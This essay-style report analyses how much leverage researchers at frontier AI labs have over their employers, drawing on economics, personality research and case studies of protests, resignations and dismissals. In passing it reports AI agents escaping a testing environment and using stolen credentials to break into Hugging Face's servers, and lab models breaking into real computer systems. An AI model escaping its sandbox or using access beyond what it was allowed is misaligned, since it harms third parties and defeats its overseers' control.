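By the same logic, candidates for promotion have a reason to keep quiet, although Lazear and Rosen don't discuss this. When candidates are close, a small mark against one of them can decide the result. If a top post is worth $100 million more than the alternative, and publicly disagreeing with management reduces someone's chance of getting it by two percentage points, the disagreement costs them $2 million on average. This cost rises with the value of the post, so someone with a cause could spend a decade being rewarded for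 not voicing or pursuing it.

Real labs differ from the model, mostly in ways that worsen the odds. Lazear and Rosen assume that somebody wins the prize at the end of a single contest, whereas founders hold many of the top posts at the labs and may not leave. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The company had the same seven co-founders throughout, so employees per founder rose from about 130 to over 750.

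Growth does create new middle-management posts, and people who arrived early had the best chance of filling them. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that, earlier in the hiring boom, Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 within a year. For each of those 300, the company now has about 17 other employees, many of whom presumably needed a manager. Anyone joining in late 2026 has thousands of colleagues ahead of them, and the company would need to grow about as quickly again to give them the same opportunity.

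### Headcount, hiring and pay

Comparable headcounts for the other labs are harder to find. Pasricha gives 770 employees for OpenAI in the same period, up from 375 that February. The company has grown a lot since then. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that it had roughly 200 people in London by April 2026 and had leased an office there with room for 544. Google, Meta and SpaceX employ their AI researchers within much larger companies, so their total headcounts are a poor guide to how many people build the models.

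The labs don't routinely publish how many people apply for each job, so any estimate of the chance of getting hired is missing important data. Job advertisements are a poor substitute. FirstIn, a service that tracks company job boards, counted 749 open roles across 33 teams at OpenAI on 21 August 2026 (*OpenAI hiring trends*, 2026). One advertisement, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been up for 3.2 years, and another, for an alignment researcher, for two. Only some of the possible explanations would give a researcher leverage. FirstIn suggests that long-open roles usually mean a high bar, unattractive pay or candidates who decline, but OpenAI may also keep hiring for the same kind of role and never take the advertisement down.

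Pay is better documented. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025. Ingham calculates from its accounts that the average salary was roughly £794,000 and the total cost per person about £2.3 million. Share awards made up £168 million of the £258 million total, or about £1.5 million per person. The subsidiary does commercial work as well as research, so the figures don't cover only researchers, and a few very large awards could have raised the average.

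Anthropic's costs are on a similar scale. Its personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. That would be nearly $600,000 per employee for six months, even if all 5,300 of its September employees had been there since the start of the year. The company spent almost three times as much, $8.945 billion, on computing and infrastructure. A lab with that budget can easily pay a valued researcher more to avoid making a concession.

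The stock-market listing in November 2026 made employees' shares worth far more than their salaries. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) values the combined equity of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The typical employee has much less. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median is probably nearer $10 million. Each founder has over $20 billion.

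These gains differ from the pay packages worth hundreds of millions that labs offered to a few elite scientists in 2025. Labs make such offers because they need a particular person now. An early employee may have $100 million because they accepted shares when the company was small, and could be quite easy to replace today. An employee's wealth from a lab is therefore a poor guide to their leverage over it. It also brings little formal control, because the founders' special share outvotes all the other stockholders on most questions.

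### How unvested shares weaken both exit and voice

Employees who are promised shares as pay come to own them on a schedule, called vesting, and usually forfeit any unvested shares if they leave early. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months, because of concerns about safety. He said that employees must stay for six months before their stock vests, so he left two months too soon to get any (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

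Employees who leave give up their unvested shares, so the more they hold, the more they have to dislike the lab's policy before they would leave for an equally good job. Managers know this and can take threats to resign less seriously. Suppose the senior researcher in the table receives a large grant, and the chance that they quit if the lab refuses their demand falls from 15% to 8%. The expected cost of refusing is then $24 million, and the lab should no longer agree to a delay that costs $40 million. Until the grant vests, it also weakens the researcher's position in every other dispute.

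Voice becomes riskier because a lab can dismiss people who speak out, and a dismissed employee may lose the same shares as one who resigns. Employees also have a reason to avoid damaging the company in public for as long as they hold shares, even vested ones. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Leaving with nothing probably made his warning more believable, but few people will want to give up that much to be believed.

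Unvested shares deter departures least among the researchers who already have the most leverage. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of elite researchers, along with considerable freedom to air their views online. A rival lab may also offer new shares to replace those a recruit would forfeit, but a government department or a charity could hardly do the same for someone giving up millions of dollars. Unvested shares therefore discourage researchers from moving into public office or independent criticism much more than from joining a competitor, where they will help build the same kind of system.

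Once employees can sell their shares, the effect begins to reverse. FinanzNachrichten's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, while the founders have to wait considerably longer. Someone who owned $10 million of stock could have sold $1 million that day. On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo asked whether many employees would leave (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). In Emerson's terms, rich employees depend less on the lab because it has less to offer them, and they can afford to object or leave. They still have no leverage unless the lab depends on them, and an engineer who retires at 35 only leaves the lab with a job to fill. The money may matter more outside the lab, where it could pay for a political campaign or a new research group.

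### How long the scarcity could last

A lab would depend less on its researchers if AI could do the research, and all the labs are trying to build AI that can. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company warns in its filing that it will lose to rivals if this fails. The most valuable researchers are therefore working on technology that could make them replaceable.

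Engineers will probably lose leverage first. Forethought's Tom Davidson expects AI to master coding and mathematics before strategic planning, because a computer can check the answers during training. An engineer loses leverage once the remaining staff, with AI's help, could cover the work of anyone who left, even if no model can do the whole job. If that help cut the cost of losing the engineer in the table from $1 million to $250,000, it would take 3,200 engineers acting together, instead of 800, to match the cost of the delay.

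Senior researchers might hope to be safer, because much of their value lies in judging which experiments are worth running. A computer can check a program in seconds, but testing a research idea may take weeks of expensive experiments, so AI may have less feedback to learn from.

But labs have a strong reason to automate this judgement too. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in six months, and even a small improvement in how it uses the research share of that would be worth a lot. Choosing a problem to work on and persuading a lab to spend a large part of its computing budget on it may be harder to automate.

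Researchers' leverage may not decline steadily, because AI also makes each remaining researcher more productive. Losing someone who directs a hundred AI agents could hurt a lab more than losing someone who works alone. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, while the company kept hiring quickly. Revenue per employee doesn't measure what a lab loses when one person leaves, and many of the new hires won't have been researchers. Still, there is no sign in these figures yet that Anthropic needs fewer people. A few researchers' leverage could keep growing until shortly before AI can do the last part of their job, then fall very quickly.

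That would favour people whose skills are already scarce, because they can press their employers now, while a resignation would still hurt the lab. A student who needs four years to become that valuable is betting that the same skills will still be scarce at the end of 2030.

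## Personality studies and experiments: who seeks power, who gets it and how they use it

One person at a lab may be happy to run experiments for twenty years, while another with equally scarce skills wants to run the company. Psychologists and economists have studied which people want power, whether ruthless people are better at getting it, and how well people who ask for it do the job. There don't seem to be any published personality tests of frontier-lab staff or leaders, or any systematic data on their motives. The evidence comes from students, office workers and managers elsewhere, so it can only suggest what to expect at a lab.

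### Who wants to be in charge

Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Motivation to Lead as Mediator*, asked 750 university students in Singapore about their personalities and whether they planned to become leaders. Students who enjoyed leading and saw themselves as leaders tended to plan on it, with a correlation of 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So did students who felt a duty to lead, with a correlation of 0.45. Willingness to lead without any personal benefit was almost unrelated to plans to lead, with a correlation of 0.06.

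Narcissism, which combines self-importance with a need for admiration, predicted plans to lead even among equally extraverted students. Kennedy and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which narcissism correlated at 0.51 with enjoying leadership and at 0.31 with feeling a duty to lead. Someone who craves admiration may therefore sincerely feel obliged to take charge, which is one reason it's hard to tell people with a cause from people who want power for its own sake.

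These are students' descriptions of themselves, and planning to lead is much easier than getting the chance. Another meta-analysis, *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissists actually became leaders more often than other people, apparently because they were more extraverted, but were no more effective once they had the job.

### Whether positions of power attract dishonest people

Economists have tested honesty with dice games in which players can earn more by cheating without being caught. Hanna and Wang's *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017) found that students in India who cheated were more likely to want government jobs. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Dishonest students prefer government careers*, the researchers asked 669 students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for higher totals. An honest total averages 147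 and should reach 173 only about 1% of the time, yet 34% of students reported totals that high.

Students who appeared to cheat in Hanna and Wang's game were 6.3% more likely to want government work, according to The College Fix, a student news site. The difference is small, but the game seems to reflect real behavior, because civil servants who cheated in it also behaved more corruptly at work. Students with more concern for others were less likely to want government jobs. Hanna and Wang calculated that choosing the most able applicants would not have changed the average propensity for corruption. Frontier labs select very hard for ability, and this result gives no reason to think that doing so gets them more honest staff.

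Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite in Denmark, where honest people preferred public service, while dishonest people cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. CPH Post (2019) describes a game in which students privately guessed a die roll and revealed their guess only after seeing the result. Honest players should be right one time in six. If a group claimed to be right 40% of the time, its players would have lied on roughly 23% of all rolls. This method can compare groups but can't identify individual cheats.

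The two results are compatible if dishonest people go where they expect the most money. A corrupt official in India can add bribes to a secure salary. Barfort and colleagues chose Denmark because it was the world's least corrupt country. A dishonest person there has little to gain from a government post and can earn more in business. The studies also used different games and different groups of students, so corruption may not explain all of the difference in results.

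On pay, a frontier lab looks most like the Danish private sector. Its salaries and share awards give people who mainly want money a strong reason to apply. The labs also advertise a mission, which may attract the kind of person who would join the Danish civil service. The mix of applicants has probably shifted over time towards people who want money. Anthropic's earliest employees took shares of very uncertain value, whereas applicants now can look up what the shares are worth.

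Most lab employees have few opportunities to take bribes, so the Indian result applies less well to them. It could become more relevant to the top jobs if, as Forethought fears, executives could secretly use very capable AI for their own ends. Those jobs would then offer large illicit rewards, and people who wanted such rewards would have more reason to compete for the jobs.

Both studies measured which jobs students wanted but did not follow the students through hiring and promotion. Cheating for small sums is also a poor measure of the desire for power, since an honest person may still want power.

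### Whether ruthlessness helps people get power

Examples of ruthless people who run companies don't tell us whether ruthlessness helped them, because we hear less about the ruthless people who failed, and some of the successful ones may have become ruthless only after they reached the top. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, dealt with both problems by using personality tests that American students had taken before their careers began. About 14 years later, they asked the same people how much power they had at work.

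The first study followed 457 people and combined their influence over decisions, control of subordinates and formal rank into one score. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average. Students who were one standard deviation more extraverted had about 0.25 standard deviations more power 14 years later. For disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, callous and selfish, the figure was 0.05, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.14. The second study followed another 214 people and included ratings from 540 of their coworkers. The figures were almost the same, 0.24 for extraversion and 0.02 for disagreeableness.

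The coworkers' ratings helped explain why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which correlated with having more power, but were less generous and helpful, which correlated with having less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Political behaviour, such as building alliances with influential people, had the strongest correlation with power, at 0.49, compared with 0.45 for competence. Extraverts did more of everything that correlated with power, including slightly more intimidation.

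Disagreeable people did no better in combative workplaces than in friendly ones. Among the 317 people whose grades the researchers had, good grades didn't help either. All of them had got into a selective university, so ability may still matter. But the result should worry a talented researcher who expects the quality of their work to carry them into management.

The participants had all attended elite American universities, and the first study left out anyone in an organisation with fewer than five employees, which would exclude the founder of a very new company. Few participants are likely to have run anything as large as a frontier lab. The results are therefore a better guide to ordinary promotion than to competition for the very top positions. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly cover electoral politics, although he expected disagreeable politicians to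 have trouble keeping the allies they need.

An agreeable person therefore doesn't need to become ruthless to rise in most organisations. But disagreeable people reached powerful positions as often as everyone else, so their colleagues and bosses were not keeping them out.

Psychopathic traits are a more extreme case. In the workplace the term usually refers to a mix of boldness, impulsiveness and lack of empathy, at levels too low for a clinical diagnosis. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 samples in a 2019 meta-analysis. They found that these traits had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with leading effectively, according to the abstract reproduced in Going Concern's *Why So Many Big 4 Partners Are Psychopaths*. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

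Men with psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, but women with them were not, and people rated such women as less effective. Writing for SPSP, a society of personality psychologists, Landay and Harms suggested that a moderate level of these traits might be best for a leader, since boldness can help with hard decisions. But in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, Hedrih (2026) reports on a newer meta-analysis, which found that people with more of these traits did their tasks worse, helped colleagues less and did more to harm their workplaces.

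The link with becoming a leader also depended on how leadership was measured. According to Kennedy and colleagues, Landay's team found it for rank, speed of promotion and number of leadership posts held, but not for ratings by peers. One explanation is that people with psychopathic traits impress the managers who promote them more than the colleagues who work beside them. Landay's team recommends asking a candidate's peers and subordinates before promoting them. A lab could easily do this for a new head of research, but it wouldn't help with a founder who already controls the votes.

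### Whether people who ask to lead do it well

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 555 people, mostly students, at the University of Essex. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be a manager, knowing that managers and workers would earn the same on average. Extraverts, risk-takers and men wanted the job most. In 20 sessions the researchers gave the job to the people who wanted it most, and in the other 19 they chose managers at random.

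Each manager led four different teams of three, which let the researchers separate good management from the luck of having clever teammates. The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems for about eight minutes, and the manager decided who worked on what. A team's score was its lowest score across the three types of problem, so a manager absorbed in their own puzzles could easily miss the type that was holding the team back.

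Teams whose managers had asked for the job scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time (p = 0.09), and the gap shrank to about 0.10 once the researchers allowed for differences such as skill. They also randomised only 39 whole sessions but calculated the uncertainty as if all 728 team results were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. It's safer to conclude that wanting the job was no sign of being good at it than to conclude, as Weidmann and colleagues do, that people who want to be in charge perform worse.

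People who wanted to manage were also more overconfident about how well they had done. Among the managers who had asked for the job, those who rated their own people skills highly tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of −0.37). The more extraverted of these managers also got less out of their teams. Extraversion best predicted power in Anderson's studies, so organisations may be promoting people for a trait that doesn't help them manage. But the pattern was much weaker among managers chosen by lottery, and the researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory.

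Two tests did predict good management in the lottery group, one of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and one of skill at allocating limited resources. The researchers estimated that managers chosen by the second test would be 0.7 standard deviations better than those who put themselves forward. The same skill predicted performance among grocery-store managers at a large South American retailer. Dividing staff and computing power among projects is a large part of running a frontier lab, so this finding may apply to labs better than most.

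Solving puzzles for eight minutes is still very different from managing researchers for years. In the experiment, whoever most wanted the job got it, whereas an ambitious lab employee has to persuade somebody to promote them. Employers seem to notice skill. The researchers found LinkedIn career histories for 73 of the managers, and those who had performed one standard deviation better in the experiment received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. Founders are closer to the self-selected managers, since nobody appoints them, although investors and customers can abandon a bad one.

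### What power does to the people who hold it

Anderson and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that power makes people behave badly. The suggestion would explain why so many powerful people seem unpleasant even though unpleasantness didn't help them rise. However, the researchers tested personality again when they measured power, and disagreeable people still had no more power than anyone else. If power had made people much more disagreeable, the more powerful participants should have been more disagreeable by then. But people may not notice this kind of change in themselves, and most of the participants probably had only moderate power.

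Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2015, using games with real money. Leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and could earn more by choosing options that left the group worse off overall. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. A second experiment with 240 people again linked power to selfish choices, most strongly among leaders with high testosterone. Honest people behaved better at the start, but power affected them too. The same team ran both experiments, so the second is weaker support than a replication by other researchers would be.

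Other researchers failed to replicate a more famous finding about power. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that, in an experiment with 42 participants, holding an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes changed people's hormone levels and made them take more risks. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 participants and found that the poses made people feel more powerful but changed neither their hormone levels nor their behaviour. We can't learn much from such short experiments about how ten years in charge of a company changes someone.

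Bendahan's results suggest that people with a cause who plan to acquire power first and use it well later shouldn't rely on their present honesty to stop them from misusing it. While they still want limits on their power, they could reduce the risk by committing in advance to ones that other people can enforce.

### The danger from a few malevolent people

In 2020 the researchers David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that malevolent people in power could do lasting harm to humanity, especially if they controlled advanced AI. They used "malevolent" to describe people with high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They pointed to dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and argued that these traits can increase both the desire for power and the ability to win it.

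The weak correlations in Landay's meta-analysis do little to answer this worry, because averages are a poor guide to rare and extreme cases. Suppose that 2% of people have these traits to a dangerous degree, and that they are as likely as anyone else to reach the top. Among 20 powerful leaders, there would then be a 33% chance that at least one was dangerous. If the traits made people one and a half times as likely to reach the top, the chance would rise to 46%. The 2% is only an illustration, but most of the risk in this example comes from failing to filter out malevolent people, rather than from any advantage they have. Anderson's finding that disagreeable people rise as often as others is therefore consistent with the argument.

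Historical dictators are weaker evidence. Hitler, Stalin and Mao rose through political violence or revolution, where ruthlessness may help much more than it does in a company that has to keep its scientists. A list of malevolent dictators also leaves out the malevolent people who went to prison or lost their jobs. Impulsiveness, which often accompanies psychopathic traits, makes such failures more likely. It isn't clear how many malevolent people could stay patient and likeable for the years it takes to rise through a lab.

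Althaus and Baumann wanted researchers to develop tests of malevolence that people can't manipulate, so that organisations could screen candidates for the most powerful jobs. Ordinary questionnaires won't work, because a clever candidate can give the answers that the employer wants. A malevolent person may also have sincere ideals, so years of devotion to AI safety wouldn't rule out malevolence. People could abuse a test that organisations trusted too much, since rivals for a job would have a strong motive to accuse each other of failing it.

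Screening would also come too late for the founders who already run labs or the companies that own them. Limits such as independent audits and shared access to the best models are more useful here because they don't require anyone to judge the leader's character. Before spending years helping a leader gain power, an employee could ask people who used to report to that leader what it was like, whether or not screening or limits are in place.

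## Case reports: researchers who pressed their own companies

Employees of AI companies have pressed their employers in public since at least 2018. They have signed letters, argued on internal message boards, funded a political group opposed to one that their company's president supported, and resigned. A few have lost their jobs. These cases are the closest available test of whether scarce researchers have the leverage that theory predicts. The results are hard to judge because companies rarely admit that their staff forced a decision, and staff who wanted a change readily believe they caused it.

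### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google started supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build technology for war. About a thousand more signed over the following weeks, and around a dozen people resigned.

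In June, Google told staff it would let the contract lapse in 2019. Pichai then published principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. The employees therefore won most of their first demand and part of their second.

The greater danger for Google was that the best machine-learning researchers would stop wanting to work there, since a dozen resignations can't have worried a company of about 85,000 people. Giving in was also cheap. Executives put the contract at about $9 million, and although leaked emails suggested that it might grow to $250 million a year, Google's parent company took in well over $100 billion in 2018. Hostile press coverage and a letter from outside academics also put pressure on Google, but much of that attention began with the employees' complaints, so the employees probably deserve most of the credit.

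The protest had little visible effect on how the American military uses AI. It kept Google out of Maven, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. It also restrained Google's weapons work for less than seven years, until February 2025, when the company dropped its pledge not to build weapons.

### The letter that helped restore Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s meltdown*, describes the weekend that followed. Employees protested, and investors including Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the company, pressed for his return. The board refused and hired an outsider, Emmett Shear, as chief executive. By Monday morning more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back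 in charge within five days of his dismissal.

No other staff action at a frontier lab has achieved so much so quickly. Seven in ten employees were threatening to leave at once, so if the board had refused, it might soon have had little of the company left to govern. The threat was believable because Microsoft had just hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, where the signers expected to find jobs.

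The order of events gives some idea of what moved the board. Investors and protesting employees had failed to move it over the weekend, before staff threatened to leave en masse. But Microsoft hired Altman at almost the same time as the letter appeared, and the two depended on each other. OpenAI could have survived losing Altman and Brockman if everyone else had stayed, and many of the staff might have hesitated to sign if Microsoft hadn't offered them somewhere to go.

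The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been about to let them sell some of their shares to outside investors, in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Confino notes that Altman's departure put the sale at risk and could have cost them a very large payout. Some signers no doubt admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, but nobody can tell how many would have signed without the sale. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's decision, signed the letter and said he regretted his role.

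The result should trouble anyone who plans to use staff leverage to make AI safer. Fortune (2024) later reported that three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The employees had used their leverage to remove people who had a formal right to restrain the company. Staff are powerful when most of them want the same thing, and in November 2023 most of them wanted Altman back. A researcher can't expect the same help with a cause that only a tenth of their colleagues support.

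### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) reports that the signers included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

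The letter's signers addressed their request to governments, and only indirectly to their own employers. This made sense, because a lab that slows down alone loses customers and falls behind its rivals, while a slowdown that binds every lab harms each of them much less. Executives could agree with the letter without giving anything up immediately, which also made it safer to sign.

The drawback is that a government doesn't depend on these researchers as a lab does. A valued scientist's resignation would affect OpenAI within weeks but have no direct effect on the US government. The coalition also represented a much smaller share of employees than the one in 2023. Its 1,100 signers were spread across several companies, of which Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by September.

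At the end of September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". It commits the companies to build adequate safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). This falls short of an international system for controlling the pace of development. Companies had reported more security incidents since July, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House and the companies would have had plenty of reasons to sign something even if no employee had written to them.

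The letter may have done more for the employees themselves. People often keep quiet until they know how many others agree with them, and the letter publicly listed 1,100 names. By September, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic were posting their own estimates of the chance that AI would kill everyone. Some of them would probably have done so anyway after a summer of alarming incidents.

### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

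In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group said the couple would give the same amount in 2026. Brockman described the gift as personal, but OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

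*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes what happened next, based on several newspapers' reports. In February the group told *The New York Times* that the second payment would come by the end of March, but it had not come by the end of June. Brockman said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages. It reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a company blog post. OpenAI then published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he had no plans to give more "at this time". The public did not find out until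 30 September.

Brockman's message to the employees is the best evidence that they mattered. In it, he apologised for the trouble the donation had caused them. He didn't say that this was why he had stopped giving, although that is the natural reading. The employees had no formal power over his personal money. Their leverage was that a president who works with his researchers every day would rather not have them angry with him.

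The main rival explanation is that he had his own doubts. If he already disliked some of the group's choices in May, he may have wanted a reason to stop. The missed payment in the first quarter also came before the June messages. It could mean that he was hesitating for his own reasons, or that employees' complaints had been having an effect for months. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in saying that pressure works.

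Some of OpenAI's staff pledged a combined sum of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance in July. The pledge can't have changed Brockman's mind, because he had told staff the month before that he had no plans to give more. If employees' complaints did stop his second payment to Leading the Future, they kept about 125 times as much money out of politics as the group pledged. Leading the Future still had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so losing the payment reduced its budget but didn't cripple it.

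### OpenAI's late support for state bills

OpenAI's employees also claim some credit for the company's support for the Illinois and California bills, while the company attributes that support to its own view of the technology. People close to the labs gave Curi a more calculating explanation, that executives now expect some regulation whatever they do and would rather shape the rules than fight them.

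The timing fits the last explanation best. OpenAI backed the California bill at the last moment, and a company adapting to a law it can't stop will tend to endorse it late, once it is likely to pass. But the endorsement would also have come late if researchers had spent months winning an argument inside the company. It may have changed OpenAI's reputation more than the law, because legislators had done most of their work by then.

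A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer acting as a leader on policy. This is some of the more convincing testimony about the researchers' influence because the source had no reason to flatter them, though they may have wanted to embarrass the company. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

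Curi found policymakers frustrated with companies that oppose a proposal one month and support it the next. If researchers pressure their lab into changing its position but can't make the change last, officials will give less weight to whatever the lab says, even when it says what the researchers want.

### Leaving in protest

Sutskever and Jan Leike had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, and Leike publicly accused the company of investing too little in the team's work. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by saying it would accept release delays if it hadn't met its safety bar. But OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across the company.

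This is the outcome to fear under Hirschman's theory, since the departures removed the two people best placed to argue for the team. They may also have left because they were already losing the argument. OpenAI has since broken up its AGI readiness group and, in August 2026, the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. If resignations had frightened the company into protecting its safety teams, at least one of the three would probably have survived.

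Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, partly because, he wrote on his Substack, the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that he also thought people dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from inside the industry, so he expected to be more persuasive at a nonprofit. This is a good argument for leaving if someone's main tool is public persuasion, but not if their influence comes from running experiments on unreleased models.

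One departure did produce a clear concession. OpenAI had been asking people who left to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel their vested equity if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. After the news site Vox exposed the practice that May, Altman apologised, and within a week OpenAI had released former employees from the terms. OpenAI gave up little by agreeing and would have been very embarrassed to resist. The change also removed one way of silencing people who leave, which makes it more useful to later critics than such a small concession might seem.

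Some former employees have gone to officials who could give the company orders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes how a group of them joined independent experts in 2025 to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. The restructuring went ahead that October, but with conditions such as the safety committee's power to stop a release. The attorneys general were already reviewing the plan and also heard from other critics, so the former employees at most helped these officials use their existing power.

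Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any of these. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. He announced on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his audience at more than 100 million people overnight.

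Stanciuc (2026) argued in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He didn't accuse Anthropic of a particular wrong, and he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he expected that any company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

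Coxon couldn't threaten to withhold his work, because he had already left and Anthropic could find another pretraining researcher. Instead, he had public attention, and two current employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

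Hubinger's reply probably did more than a second resignation would have. Readers could dismiss Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, much more easily than Hubinger, who was in charge of the work he said was behind. Hubinger also kept his job and his access to the models. But he could say this partly because he defended the company's intentions, and someone who thought Anthropic was acting in bad faith might not have had the same freedom.

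It's difficult to find a decision that Coxon changed. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but Sanders had already been calling for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown in the same month. But Amodei had also seen the July letter and a summer of incidents in which his own company's models had broken into real computer systems, so Coxon was at most one of several reasons. Coxon mainly seems to have told a very large audience something people in the industry had been saying to each other for years.

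### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks later, on 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers it no longer trusted, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

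All three had been outspoken. On 10 September, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. On 11 September, less than three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

They answered in an open letter on 8 October, and each gave a different account of what had happened:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.
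- Wang said OpenAI had told her that she was losing her job for opening an executive's email. By her account the company had given her access for recruiting, failed to remove it when she asked, and heard from her "within minutes" when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. The letter said that he had the support of board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

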